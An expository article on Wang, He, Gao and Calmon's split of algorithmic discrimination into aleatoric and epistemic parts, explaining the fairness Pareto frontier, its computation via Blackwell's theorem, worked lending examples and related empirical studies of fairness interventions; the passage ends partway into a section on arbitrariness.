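# Flavio Calmon on aleatoric and epistemic discrimination and the limits of fairness interventions

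## Discrimination from the data and discrimination from the model

A classifier is a computer program that uses data about a person to predict which category they belong to, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a student will pass. Institutions use these predictions in lending, bail, hiring and medicine. The predictions can serve some groups worse than others, which researchers call algorithmic discrimination. To reduce it, they have developed fairness interventions, algorithms that change a model's data, training or outputs to make its decisions more equal across groups such as sexes or races.

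A 2022 survey by Hort and colleagues counted nearly 400 fairness interventions from the previous decade: 123 that alter the training data (pre-processing), 212 that act during training (in-processing) and 56 that adjust the outputs of a finished model (post-processing). Comparing these interventions shows which performs best, but not how much improvement is still possible. If the best one is right 80% of the time at some level of fairness, 85% might be possible, or 80% might be the limit.

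Hao Wang, Luxi He, Rui Gao and Flavio Calmon took up that question in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023). Calmon and He were at Harvard, Wang at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Gao at the University of Texas at Austin. A first version went online on 27 January 2023 as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination in Classification*. Luxi He's Harvard College thesis, dated 30 June 2023, covers the same work, and the finished paper was a NeurIPS spotlight that year. Their conference slides use information theory's distinction between achievability results, which present a method that reaches some level of performance, and converses, which prove that no method can pass a certain level. Fairness interventions are achievability results. Earlier researchers had worked out limits for restricted cases, such as two labels or a single fairness constraint, and Wang and colleagues wanted a general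 converse.

### Three measures of group fairness

X denotes a person's recorded features, Y the true label (such as repays or defaults), S the group attribute (such as sex or race), and Ŷ the classifier's prediction. The classifier may use chance, and X may or may not include S. The base classifier is the ordinary model to which someone applies a fairness intervention. The Bayes optimal classifier is an ideal that requires full knowledge of the data distribution. For each set of features, it predicts the most common label among people who share them. It is the most accurate classifier possible without a fairness constraint, but it still makes mistakes because people with identical features can have different labels.

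Wang and colleagues use three group fairness requirements. Each has a tolerance α between 0 and 1 and must hold for every pair of groups s and s′ and for all labels.

- Statistical parity: each prediction is about equally common in every group.
  |Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | S = s) − Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | S = s′)| ≤ α_SP
- Equalized odds: among people with the same true label, each prediction is about equally likely in every group.
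  |Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | S = s, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | S = s′, Y = y)| ≤ α_EO
- Overall accuracy equality: the classifier is right about equally often in every group.
  |Pr(Ŷ = Y | S = s) − Pr(Ŷ = Y | S = s′)| ≤ α_OAE

A classifier can meet some fairness criteria and miss another by a wide margin. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan. A classifier that predicted every case correctly would meet equalized odds and overall accuracy equality exactly, but would miss statistical parity by 30 percentage points.

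### The frontier and the gap

The central definition is the fairness Pareto frontier, or FairFront:

FairFront(α_SP, α_EO, α_OAE) = the maximum of Pr(Ŷ = Y) over all classifiers that satisfy the three constraints.

"All classifiers" means every possible classifier, regardless of its form or how long it would take to find. FairFront therefore depends only on the joint distribution of S, X and Y and on the fairness requirements. When all three tolerances are 1, the constraints have no effect and FairFront equals the accuracy of the Bayes optimal classifier.

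Aleatoric discrimination is the unfairness or loss of accuracy that the data distribution makes unavoidable for any classifier, and the frontier measures it. Epistemic discrimination is the gap between a given classifier and the frontier, and it comes from choices made in building the model.

A toy case shows how the data alone can force a loss. Suppose a lender has two groups of applicants of equal size, and half the people in each would repay. The lender's data show exactly who would repay in group A, but the lender has no data on group B. With no fairness constraint, the best classifier is right about everyone in A and half of B, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Under exact equalized odds, accuracy falls to at most 50%. The lender can't distinguish B's repayers from its defaulters, so both must get loans at the same rate. Equalized odds then requires the same of A's repayers and defaulters,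 even though the lender can tell them apart perfectly. With a tolerance of 0.2, the maximum accuracy is 60%. No training method can raise these limits. A classifier that stays within the 0.2 tolerance and is right 55% of the time also has five points of epistemic discrimination, which a better model could in principle remove.

The word "discrimination" is used a little loosely here. Suppose the files determined every label in both groups, and the frontier was 100% at every tolerance. A lender who ignored the files and tossed a coin would treat everyone alike but still show 50 points of epistemic discrimination. The gap measures how far a classifier's accuracy falls below the frontier at a given level of unfairness, whatever the cause. Similarly, a low but flat frontier indicates labels that are hard to predict for everybody. Fairness reduces the achievable accuracy only where the frontier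 drops as the tolerance shrinks.

Discrimination from the data and discrimination from the model need different fixes, so a developer who confuses them will spend money on the wrong one. If one group has many more missing features in the training data, Wang and colleagues argue, collecting data will help more than using a more complex model or another training strategy. If instead the model class cannot represent the pattern in one group, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, more data on that group will not close the disparity.

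Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, had already made a case for diagnosis before treatment. They take an error measure such as the false negative rate, average it over many random training sets, and split the difference between two groups into three parts:

discrimination = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

N is noise, the error that remains even for the Bayes optimal classifier. B is bias, the error that arises when the model's typical prediction differs from the optimal one. V is variance, the error that arises when predictions vary between training sets. The remedy for a difference in bias is a more flexible model, for a difference in variance more training examples, and for a difference in noise new variables. In their study of hospital data, the accuracy of mortality predictions for cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between protected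 groups.

Noise corresponds roughly to aleatoric discrimination, and bias and variance to epistemic discrimination. But Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can be free of discrimination on average only if it uses additional information or has extra bias or variance. Most fairness interventions offset the difference in noise with a difference in bias or variance. The decomposition measures the extra bias but doesn't show whether the same fairness was possible with a smaller loss of accuracy. The frontier does, because it gives the best accuracy available at each level of fairness. A model with deliberately added bias can lie on the frontier and so have no epistemic discrimination.

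### The borrowed terms and their critics

The names come from research on uncertainty in machine learning, where aleatoric uncertainty remains because the same features can go with different labels, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the best model. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare the two kinds of discrimination with the two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic discrimination comes from not knowing the best fair model. More information reduces it, as it reduces epistemic uncertainty, because a data scientist who knows more can choose a more effective intervention. Unlimited data and a flexible enough learner remove epistemic uncertainty, and similarly, leading interventions come close to the frontier when the distribution is known.

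Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, yet the advice for a group that suffers aleatoric discrimination because of missing features is to collect more data. Adding more people from the same source doesn't change the distribution or the frontier, but collecting fuller records on each person changes the distribution and can move the frontier. Aleatoric discrimination is therefore a fixed limit only for someone who has to work with the existing data.

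In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the parent distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unsound, because researchers use the two words for far more than two concepts. "Aleatoric" alone has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data, and an average over the model's parameters that only estimates this last quantity. In general these are different numbers. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead define uncertainty in terms of a decision and a loss, as the loss one expects from the best action given one's beliefs. Its reducible part is the amount by which further data will lower it. That amount depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for gathering data, so a change of policy may change the share of the uncertainty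 that counts as irreducible.

Wang and colleagues' definitions hold up better against this criticism than their terms do. FairFront is defined for a fixed loss (the share of wrong predictions) and a fixed distribution, and it covers all classifiers, so it doesn't depend on any model's beliefs. In Bickford Smith and colleagues' scheme, it is closest to data dispersion, the loss that remains even for someone who acts on the true distribution. The gap to the frontier resembles what they call discrepancy, the excess loss from acting on a model's predictions instead. Bickford Smith and colleagues define both quantities precisely and distinguish them from the model's own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues could therefore reply that they adopted the terms without the confusion.

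In their closing remarks, Wang and colleagues list misreported data and measurement errors as sources of aleatoric discrimination. In an appendix on future work, they list noisy labels and noisy group attributes as sources of epistemic discrimination. Both can be right, because errors in the data used to judge a classifier shift the frontier, while errors confined to the training sample only mislead the developer about where the frontier is. But this distinction requires two distributions, one for training and one for judging, and the definition has only one. This is the kind of overloading that the critics describe. Their alternative hasn't settled the matter either. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) takes up their complaint and proposes another scheme, which builds the check against outside data into the risk as a bias term.

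### Whose features, whose labels

Another objection is about what "inherent in the data distribution" means, and it applies even if we accept the definitions. The distribution describes features and labels as somebody recorded them, and the record may be worse for some people than for others.

For features, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with exam scores in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* Half of each group is qualified, and qualified members of both groups score 4 on average. Unqualified members average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group, so the exam is worse at separating qualified from unqualified members of the unprivileged group. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The most accurate pass marks are then 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group, which wrongly reject about 2.3% and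 6.7% of their qualified members. Lowering the second mark to 2 equalizes these rates but raises the unprivileged group's total error from about 6.7% to 9.1%. FairFront would count this kind of loss as aleatoric discrimination. If the exam had worked equally well for both groups, with unqualified members averaging 0 in each, a pass mark of 2 would have been both the fairest and the most accurate.

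Dutta and colleagues prove, using an approximation to the error rate, that such ideal distributions always exist in their setting. However, many ideal distributions can fit the same observed data, and the theorem does not identify the real one. Their second result is more useful in practice. It shows that a new feature helps exactly when it adds information about the label, for that group, beyond what the old features provide. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, doubt that collecting more data on marginalized people is a reasonable remedy. Dutta and colleagues had anticipated a related worry, that extra data collection puts an unfair burden on the unprivileged group. They argue that applicants for a loan or a job seek the decision willingly, and that an institution can collect the extra features from everyone.

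This analysis assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 in each would repay a loan, but a biased loan officer has recorded 20 of the 50 in one group as defaulters. A classifier that reproduces the records perfectly has 100% accuracy and satisfies equalized odds, since that requirement compares people with the same recorded label. If the features allow such a classifier, FairFront under equalized odds is 100% at every tolerance, and the classifier's measured aleatoric and epistemic discrimination are both zero. Yet it denies loans to 40% of the people in one group who would repay. Statistical parity would be violated, with 50% of one group approved and 30% of the other, but it would be violated by the same amount if the difference in repayment were real.

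The example is realistic. Cooper and Abrams point to redlining in the United States, where lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. Accuracy in this research usually means agreement with known labels, so a model trained on such records scores well by repeating them. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping positive labels in the disadvantaged group damaged fairness considerably more than shrinking that group's share of the data did. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on people's guesses about how students would do at school, then tested them against both the guesses and the actual outcomes. They argue that a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is unsurprising when the test labels are biased, because removing bias from the predictions makes them agree less with those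 labels. Datasets with both kinds of label are rare and often small. The one used here has 856 students, and its outcomes are probably somewhat biased too.

Wang and colleagues could reply that FairFront accepts any label. If the outcomes replace the guesses as labels, the same formula gives the frontier for the outcomes. They propose their method for studying misreported data and measurement errors, whereas Chen and colleagues had set aside historical bias in labels. This reply seems to defend the definition to the extent that better labels exist. Where they do not, one cannot tell from the dataset alone whether its labels are biased. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives conditions under which biased labelling of a fair world could have produced a given dataset. One of its example datasets meets these conditions and another probably does not, but even the first might record a real difference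 between groups.

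## How the best achievable accuracy is computed

Finding FairFront directly would mean searching through every possible rule that turns features into predictions, which is intractable even if the data distribution is known exactly. Wang and colleagues instead get an upper bound on FairFront by changing what they search over.

### From classifiers to a small table

To work out a classifier's accuracy and its fairness violations, we only need to know how often it makes each prediction for people of each group and true label. These probabilities fit in a table P, with a row for each combination of group s and label y and a column for each possible prediction ŷ:

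P₍s,y₎,ŷ = Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | S = s, Y = y)

If μ₍s,y₎ is the share of the population with group s and label y, accuracy is the sum of μ₍s,y₎ · P₍s,y₎,y over all groups and labels. Equalized odds limits the difference between two entries in the same column, for people with the same label in different groups. Statistical parity and overall accuracy equality limit differences between weighted averages of entries. With two groups and two labels, the table has eight numbers, but only four can vary freely because each row sums to 1. Adding features doesn't make the table larger.

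This example is small enough to solve by hand. A lender has equal numbers of applicants from group 0 and group 1, and half of each group would repay, so all four combinations of group and label are equally common. The lender knows each applicant's group and whether the applicant has ever missed a bill. A clean record suggests repayment and a missed bill suggests default. This signal is right for 90% of people in group 1 and 60% of people in group 0, whether or not they would repay. A lender who follows it is right 75% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible without a fairness constraint.

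### Tables that no classifier can produce

If we require only that the table's rows sum to 1 and that it meets the fairness constraints, the most accurate table under equalized odds belongs to a perfect classifier, which approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. This classifier is 100% accurate and treats the groups identically, so the resulting bound is true but useless. When Wang and colleagues computed the bound on real data, it was very close to 1 at every tolerance for equalized odds.

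They trace this looseness to earlier work. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, use nearly the same table, written as counts of true and false positives and negatives in each group. They minimize the squared error rate plus a penalty for unfairness, and require only that the counts add up to the right number of people in each group with each label. This works well for finding conflicts between fairness requirements, such as statistical parity and calibration. Calibration means that, in every group, 70% of the people who get a score of 70% have the positive label, and likewise for other scores. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar prove that, whatever the features are, a classifier can't satisfy both requirements unless the positive label is equally common in both groups.

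The limit on accuracy depends on the features, which the counts leave out. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading their frontier relative to the error of the Bayes optimal classifier, so that zero loss means matching that classifier's accuracy, not reaching 100%. In the lender example, this would put the limit under exact equalized odds at 75%, but the real limit, as we will see, is 60%. Kim and colleagues also compute a tighter frontier for a given trained classifier by allowing only tables obtainable by randomly changing its predictions. This frontier is more realistic, but another classifier might still exceed it.

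Kim and colleagues' conditions don't describe the feasible tables, which are the ones some classifier could produce from the available features. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the features carry no information about group or label. Every classifier then makes each prediction at the same rate regardless of group or label, so all the rows of a feasible table are the same. The perfect table is far outside this set, but it satisfies Kim and colleagues' conditions.

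### Blackwell's theorem as a test

The description comes from a theorem in statistics about when one source of information is better than another. Statisticians call such a source an experiment. It gives observations whose probabilities depend on some hidden fact. The statistician David Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended earlier results on this question to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. In plain words, the theorem says that the following are equivalent:

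- In every decision problem, someone who sees the first experiment can do at least as well as someone who sees the second.
- Someone could produce the second experiment from the first by adding random noise, without knowing the hidden fact.

Another equivalent condition is based on the beliefs people form after seeing each experiment's result. The average of every convex function of those beliefs must be at least as high under the first experiment as under the second.

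In the classification problem, the hidden fact is a person's group and true label, and the two experiments are the features and the prediction. A classifier produces a prediction from the features, possibly with some randomness, without seeing the true label. The noise condition describes exactly this process, so a table is feasible if and only if the features are at least as informative as the predictions in the table. We can check this through decision problems without searching for the classifier.

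Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this into an inequality. A table P is feasible exactly when the following holds for every whole number k and every choice of k lists a₁, …, aₖ of numbers between −1 and 1:

Σ_ŷ maxᵢ { aᵢᵀ Λ_μ p_ŷ } ≤ E[ maxᵢ { aᵢᵀ g(X) } ]

The right-hand side equals a player's average winnings in a betting game with k available bets. The list aᵢ gives the payoff of bet i for each combination of group and label. The vector g(X) gives the probability of each combination for a person with features X, so aᵢᵀg(X) is the expected payoff of bet i for that person. The player sees each person's features and picks the bet with the highest expected payoff.

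On the left-hand side, p_ŷ is the column of P for prediction ŷ, and Λ_μ is a diagonal matrix of the population shares μ₍s,y₎. Their product lists the share of the population that has each combination of group and label and also receives prediction ŷ. The left-hand side is therefore the average winnings of a player who learns only the prediction. Predictions contain no information that wasn't in the features, so this player can't win more than the one who saw the features. The theorem also gives the harder converse, that if a table passes the test in every game, some classifier produces it. A useful game needs at least two bets, because with only one the player has no choice to make and the two sides are always equal.

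### The lender's frontier

Two games are enough to find the lender's limits. In the first, the player bets on whether the applicant would repay or default, and a correct bet pays 1. A player who sees the payment record and the group wins 75% of the time, so the right-hand side is 0.75. A player who sees only the prediction can always bet on it and win as often as it is correct. Accuracy is therefore at most 0.75.

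If the payoffs are changed so that both bets pay only for applicants in group 0, the right-hand side is 0.30, because group 0 is half of all applicants and the record is correct for 60% of them. The left-hand side is at least the share of all applicants who are in group 0 and get a correct prediction, which is half of group 0's accuracy. Group 0's accuracy is therefore at most 0.60.

Under equalized odds with tolerance t, group 1's accuracy can exceed group 0's by at most t. Since group 0's accuracy is at most 0.60, group 1's is at most 0.60 + t, and the average of the two is at most 0.60 + t/2. At t = 0.3 this bound reaches the overall cap of 0.75, so increasing t further doesn't raise the best achievable accuracy.

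The lender can reach these limits by following the record in group 0 and reversing some predictions at random in group 1. With t = 0, the lender reverses 37.5% of group 1's predictions, which lowers that group's accuracy from 90% to 60%. The table gives the share of applicants whom the classifier predicts will repay.

| Group | True label | Following the record | Best under exact equalized odds |
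|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repays | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | Defaults | 10% | 40% |
| 0 | Repays | 60% | 60% |
| 0 | Defaults | 40% | 40% |

The frontier is 0.60 at t = 0, 0.65 at t = 0.1 and 0.75 from t = 0.3 onwards. Requiring exact equalized odds therefore lowers the best achievable accuracy by 15 points. If a fairness intervention scores 0.57 at t = 0, its epistemic gap is the 0.03 between that score and the frontier.

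These figures change if the lender can't see the group. The payment record is 40 points more accurate than a coin toss in group 1 and 10 points more accurate in group 0. A classifier that can't see the group has to use the record the same way for everyone, so its gain over a coin toss is always four times as large in group 1. Exact equalized odds requires the two gains to be equal, which is only possible if both are zero. The frontier at t = 0 then falls to 0.50, and at t = 0.1 it is about 0.58 instead of 0.65. Theorem 1 also covers this case, because removing the group from the features changes g(X). The intervention that scored 0.57 would be impossible here, so one has to compute the frontier with the features the classifier uses.

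### Finding the constraints that matter

Every choice of payoffs gives another constraint, so there are infinitely many, and most of them have no effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 fixes the number of bets k and adds constraints one at a time, starting from none:

1. Find the most accurate table that satisfies the fairness constraints and all the game constraints collected so far. This is a convex program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves reliably.
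2. Search for the game in which this table violates the inequality by the largest amount.
3. If there is no violation, stop. Otherwise add that game's constraint to the collection and go back to step 1.

Step 2 is harder because both sides of the inequality are convex functions of the payoffs, and the search minimizes the right-hand side minus the left. This kind of problem, a difference-of-convex program, may have local minima that are not the global minimum.

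For the lender under exact equalized odds, with two bets, the first pass gives the perfect table and a bound of 1. The most violated game is the one about the whole population, with a payoff of −1 for a wrong bet, which doubles the violation. Adding this game lowers the bound to 0.75 in the second pass. Several tables reach this value. If the software returns the one with 75% accuracy for every group and label, the most violated game is the one about group 0, and adding it lowers the bound to the correct 0.60 in the third pass.

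Theorem 2 assumes the algorithm can run for as long as necessary. If it stops, its table is the best one that satisfies the constraints from all games with k bets. If it never stops, every convergent subsequence of its tables has such a table as its limit. The proof is by contradiction. If the limit violated a constraint, step 2 would have kept finding violations about that large or larger, and the constraints it added would have ruled out the limit. The guarantee covers only games with k bets, so the best value under those constraints can be higher than FairFront. Allowing more bets can lower that value but cannot raise it.

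A simpler method works when the features take only a few distinct values. One lists how often each combination of feature values occurs for each group and label, treats the classifier's prediction for each combination as an unknown, and solves a linear program. The lender's problem has only four combinations, so this method quickly gives the same answers. But 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and continuous features have infinitely many.

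### Errors in the bound

With exact probabilities, Algorithm 1 gives an upper bound even if it stops early, because every feasible table satisfies the constraints it adds. In practice, g(X) is unknown, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by training a model to predict group and label together from the features. They also replace the expectation in the inequality with an average over a finite dataset. Both steps introduce errors that can make the right-hand side too large or too small.

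Suppose the lender's model estimates that the record works 55% of the time in group 0, when the true figure is 60%. The computed limit at t = 0 is then 0.55, and the intervention that scored 0.57 appears to exceed it, because the constraint has ruled out tables that real classifiers can produce. This is why Wang and colleagues call the output an upper bound only if the estimation error is small enough. If the model's estimate is instead 65%, the limit rises to 0.65 and the intervention's epistemic gap appears to be 0.08 instead of 0.03. A model that misses useful patterns in the features tends to make the limit too low, and one that overfits the sample tends to make it too high.

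Stopping early makes the bound too high. Wang and colleagues give no guarantee for any finite number of passes, so a user can't tell from the theorem how far the bound still has to fall. The bound is also too high if the software settles on a local minimum in step 2 and misses the worst violation. In both cases the output is still a valid upper bound, but some of what looks like epistemic discrimination comes from the bound being too high.

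The last source of error is the number of bets. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the number of bets needed is at most the number of groups times the number of labels, which would be four for the lender. They say that Blackwell proved the case of two and that the general case appears to be open.

A short argument suggests that even fewer bets are enough for this problem. Tossing a coin to choose between two classifiers mixes their tables, so the feasible tables form a convex set. Any table outside that set therefore scores higher than every feasible table on some linear score. A linear score is one list of payoffs for each predicted label, which makes it a game with as many bets as labels. The infeasible table fails the test in that game, so two bets would be enough for two labels. Wang and colleagues use six bets in their experiments, which never have more than five labels, so the error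 from limiting the number of bets is probably the least worrying of the errors.

### A description by thresholds

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) study the form of the classifiers on the frontier. They consider yes-or-no decisions and start from a Bayes-optimal predictor, which gives the true probability p that a person with certain features has the positive label. The decision maker has a utility for each combination of decision and outcome, with accuracy as a special case. The people affected also have utilities, and a fairness score compares average utility across groups.

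Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to p in each group, and that the thresholds may differ between groups. Suppose a lender accepts some applicants and rejects others from the same group who are more likely to repay. In the simplest case, the lender can earn more by shifting some acceptances to the likelier repayers, in a proportion that keeps the group's average utility unchanged. The lender can make such a swap unless it already uses a threshold rule.

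The threshold can also work in reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a positive decision benefits people who have the positive label and harms those who don't, like a treatment that has severe side effects for healthy patients. Along most of the frontier in that example, the best rule for one group accepts the people with the lower probabilities.

This makes it simple to compute the frontier by trying many thresholds for each group and keeping the combinations that no other combination beats. Wilms and Heitz tested 1,000 thresholds per group in both directions, for a total of four million rules. Their method requires only the distribution of p within each group, which is arguably easier to estimate than a good prediction for every person. For problems that fit their assumptions, it seems preferable to Algorithm 1 because it also identifies the classifiers to aim for.

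Equalized odds doesn't fit those assumptions because it needs two fairness scores, one for people who would repay and one for people who would default, and the theorem allows only one at a time. The lender example shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail without this assumption. Under exact equalized odds, the best classifier reverses 37.5% of group 1's predictions at random, which no threshold rule does, so it rejects some applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and accepts others with a 10% chance. If the lender only had to equalize approval rates among people who would repay, a threshold rule would be optimal again. It would accept everyone with a clean record, plus a random 75% of the group 0 applicants who had missed a bill, and its accuracy would be about 71%.

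The theorem also assumes that the rule can differ between groups. The rule doesn't always need group membership as an input for this, because other features may reveal it. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing training algorithm on Adult, a US census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Even without access to the protected attribute, the algorithm made decisions close to those from a separate threshold for each group. The lender's drop from 0.60 to 0.50 is therefore an extreme case, in which nothing else in the data reveals group membership.

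Wilms and Heitz also plotted a frontier for Adult by applying thresholds to the probabilities from a fitted logistic regression. Each point is the measured accuracy of a classifier, so the true frontier must be at least as high, apart from noise in the test data. Algorithm 1 instead approaches the frontier from above.

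## Existing interventions on complete data

Wang and colleagues first computed the frontier for four largely complete datasets and checked how close existing interventions come to it.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | Women, men |
| COMPAS | Whether a criminal defendant reoffends | African-American, Caucasian |
| German Credit | Whether a loan was a good decision | Under 25, over 25 |
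| HSLS, a study of US high school students | Mathematics score, in five bands | White, Asian, African American, other |

Calmon and his coauthors kept only six to eight features per person and divided many of them into coarse bands. In Adult, for example, age has 12 bands and weekly working hours have 14. Many people then share exactly the same features, so counting gives the probability of each group and label without training a model to estimate it.

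They ran Algorithm 1 with six bets per game and 20 passes. Their measure of unfairness was the largest violation of equalized odds. They tested five interventions, of which Reduction is in-processing and the rest are post-processing:

- Reduction retrains the model repeatedly, changing the weights on the training examples to penalize the remaining unfairness.
- EqOdds changes some predictions at random, with probabilities that depend on the group, until error rates match.
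- CalEqOdds aims for a weaker form of equalized odds that is compatible with calibrated scores.
- LevEqOpp sets a threshold for each group so that people with the positive label are equally likely to get a positive prediction.
- FairProjection replaces the model's scores with the closest scores that satisfy the fairness constraint.

Wang and Calmon had helped develop FairProjection. It is designed to output probabilities, and the experiment rounded these to yes-or-no predictions, which may have made it look worse than it is. Reduction and FairProjection each have an adjustable tolerance, so each produces a curve of accuracy against unfairness. The other three methods aim for exact equality, so each produces a single point.

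In one run with a base classifier close to Bayes optimal, the curves for Reduction and FairProjection on Adult and COMPAS came close to the frontier computed by Algorithm 1. If the estimation error is small, the true frontier lies between these curves and the computed frontier, so when they nearly meet, the computed frontier must be a tight bound and the interventions must be near the best possible.

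In another run, Wang and colleagues applied all five interventions to a random forest, a common model that combines the votes of many decision trees and may fall short of the Bayes optimal classifier. They found that the leading interventions still left only a small gap, and they report the same pattern for German Credit and HSLS. They plot the results as curves without giving numbers for the gaps, so "small" is a judgment by eye.

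They conclude that developing new interventions has diminishing returns if the only aim is more accuracy under a given group fairness constraint on clean data. A new method can add little if existing ones are already near the limit.

### Training and testing on the same people

Wang and colleagues trained every classifier on the whole dataset and then drew the test sets from the same data. If only three people in the dataset share a combination of features, and two of them earn more than $50,000, then in this experiment the true probability for that combination is two thirds by definition, and a model can learn it exactly. A practitioner with the same three records would have only a rough estimate for other people with those features.

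Wang and colleagues use this design to remove the estimation error in Algorithm 1. Otherwise, the measured gap would mix errors in the frontier with the shortcomings of the interventions. But their appendix lists limited training data, a problem practitioners face, as one cause of epistemic discrimination, so the experiment removes one cause of the gap before measuring it. The design also inflates the random forest's results, since a model that memorizes its training data does well when tested on the same data. They do state their finding with the condition "given sufficient data", and it seems well supported in that form.

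The classifiers also had access to the group attribute in all four datasets. Removing it can lower the frontier, as in the lender example. Wang and colleagues say their theory improves on much earlier work by covering this case, but they didn't test it. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how close existing interventions come to the frontier under a rule like the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits US lenders from basing decisions on race or sex.

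Wang and colleagues themselves call Adult, COMPAS and German Credit overused. They chose these datasets because code was available to run most interventions on them. HSLS was newer to fairness research, but it is only one dataset.

### A larger test on new people

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested interventions on people whose records the models hadn't seen. They avoided COMPAS because other researchers had found that it has measurement biases and features that leak the label. They avoided German Credit because it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973–1975 and has encoding errors that make it impossible to recover a person's sex.

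Their six datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows. Five came from a US census survey and had labels such as income, commuting time and employment. The sixth came from a survey of medical spending. They used 60% of each dataset for training and held out the rest for validation and testing. They combined four standard models with five pre-processing and in-processing methods, which gave 20 algorithms, and trained each with 50 random settings. Across 11 test scenarios, this came to 11,000 models.

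Comparing interventions is difficult because they often start from different base classifiers and reach different levels of unfairness. Suppose method A is 80% accurate with a fairness violation of 0.20, and method B is 78% accurate with a violation of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt address this by "unprocessing" B, which means taking its risk scores and choosing the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If this raises B's accuracy to only 79%, A has the better risk scores. One can then adjust A's thresholds until its violation is also 0.05, and A should be at least as accurate as B.

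This prediction held on every dataset. Cruz and Hardt picked the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its group thresholds to reach each level of unfairness. The adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. Hardt has some stake in this conclusion because he and two other researchers introduced this kind of post-processing in 2016, but the code and detailed results are public.

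Despite this result, fairness methods may still be useful in training. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that such a method helped by finding more accurate risk scores. One possible reason is computing time, since the Reduction algorithm took about ten times as long to train as its base model.

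This is good independent evidence for diminishing returns, because years of more elaborate methods had not improved on a simple one. However, Cruz and Hardt compared methods only with each other, so their results don't show whether a better one is possible. Wang and colleagues' bound addresses that question, but only for models tested on their own training data. Neither study measures the gap to the frontier when a model is applied to people outside its training data.

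A theorem from the 2016 work partly fills this gap. It shows that if a model's scores are close to Bayes optimal in squared error, post-processing them gives a nearly optimal classifier under equalized odds. It doesn't show whether the best available scores are that close. Cruz and Hardt think they probably are for tables of data like these, where gradient boosting (a method that builds a model from many small decision trees) works well. They didn't test images or text, so the case for diminishing returns is weaker there. Their method also requires each person's group at the time of the decision, so it doesn't help a lender who isn't allowed to use that information.

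### What small samples do to the frontier

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study the problem that Wang and colleagues' design removes. A decision maker wants a particular point on the frontier but has to estimate the model from limited data. The setting is linear regression, in which the model predicts a number and its error is the average squared difference from the true value. Two groups, red and blue, have different relationships between features and outcomes, but one model must serve both. The decision maker puts a weight λ on the red group and wants to minimize

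R_λ = λ·R_red + (1 − λ)·R_blue

where R_red and R_blue are the errors in each group. The best model for this target has the lowest possible R_λ, so an estimated model can only match it or do worse. Part of the loss comes from noise in the outcomes. If the decision maker also has to estimate how the features are distributed, there is an additional loss that grows with the difference between the groups.

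The loss can fall very unevenly across the groups. In a simplified version of the model with large samples, each group has nearly a one-half chance of ending up with a lower error than the decision maker intended, while the other group ends up with a higher one. The total loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, but this shift between groups shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as much data therefore cuts the total loss to a quarter but only halves the shift. A model's weighted error can be very close to the frontier even when the balance between the groups differs from the one its designer chose.

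Equal sample sizes don't prevent this. In one simulation, Fallah and colleagues drew 30 people each from a red group and a blue group, but the blue group's features varied 2.5 times as much. On average, estimation raised the blue group's error more than the red group's. When they drew 50 red and 30 blue people whose features varied equally, the two groups' errors rose by about the same amount, because both groups' data went into the same model.

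These numbers don't carry over to FairFront, because Fallah and colleagues define their frontier over linear models, measure unfairness as the difference in squared error between groups, and test only on simulated data. An extension to logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no labels, suggests that the same effects occur in classification. Their work gives a reason to doubt that a small gap measured on a whole dataset would stay small, and equally shared, for a developer with a few hundred records.

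### Arbitrary decisions near the frontier

Accuracy and group fairness are averages, so they don't show which individuals get which decisions. Calmon and three Harvard colleagues examined this in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023). They trained the same model ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. They then applied interventions to each copy and measured how much a person's score varied between copies.

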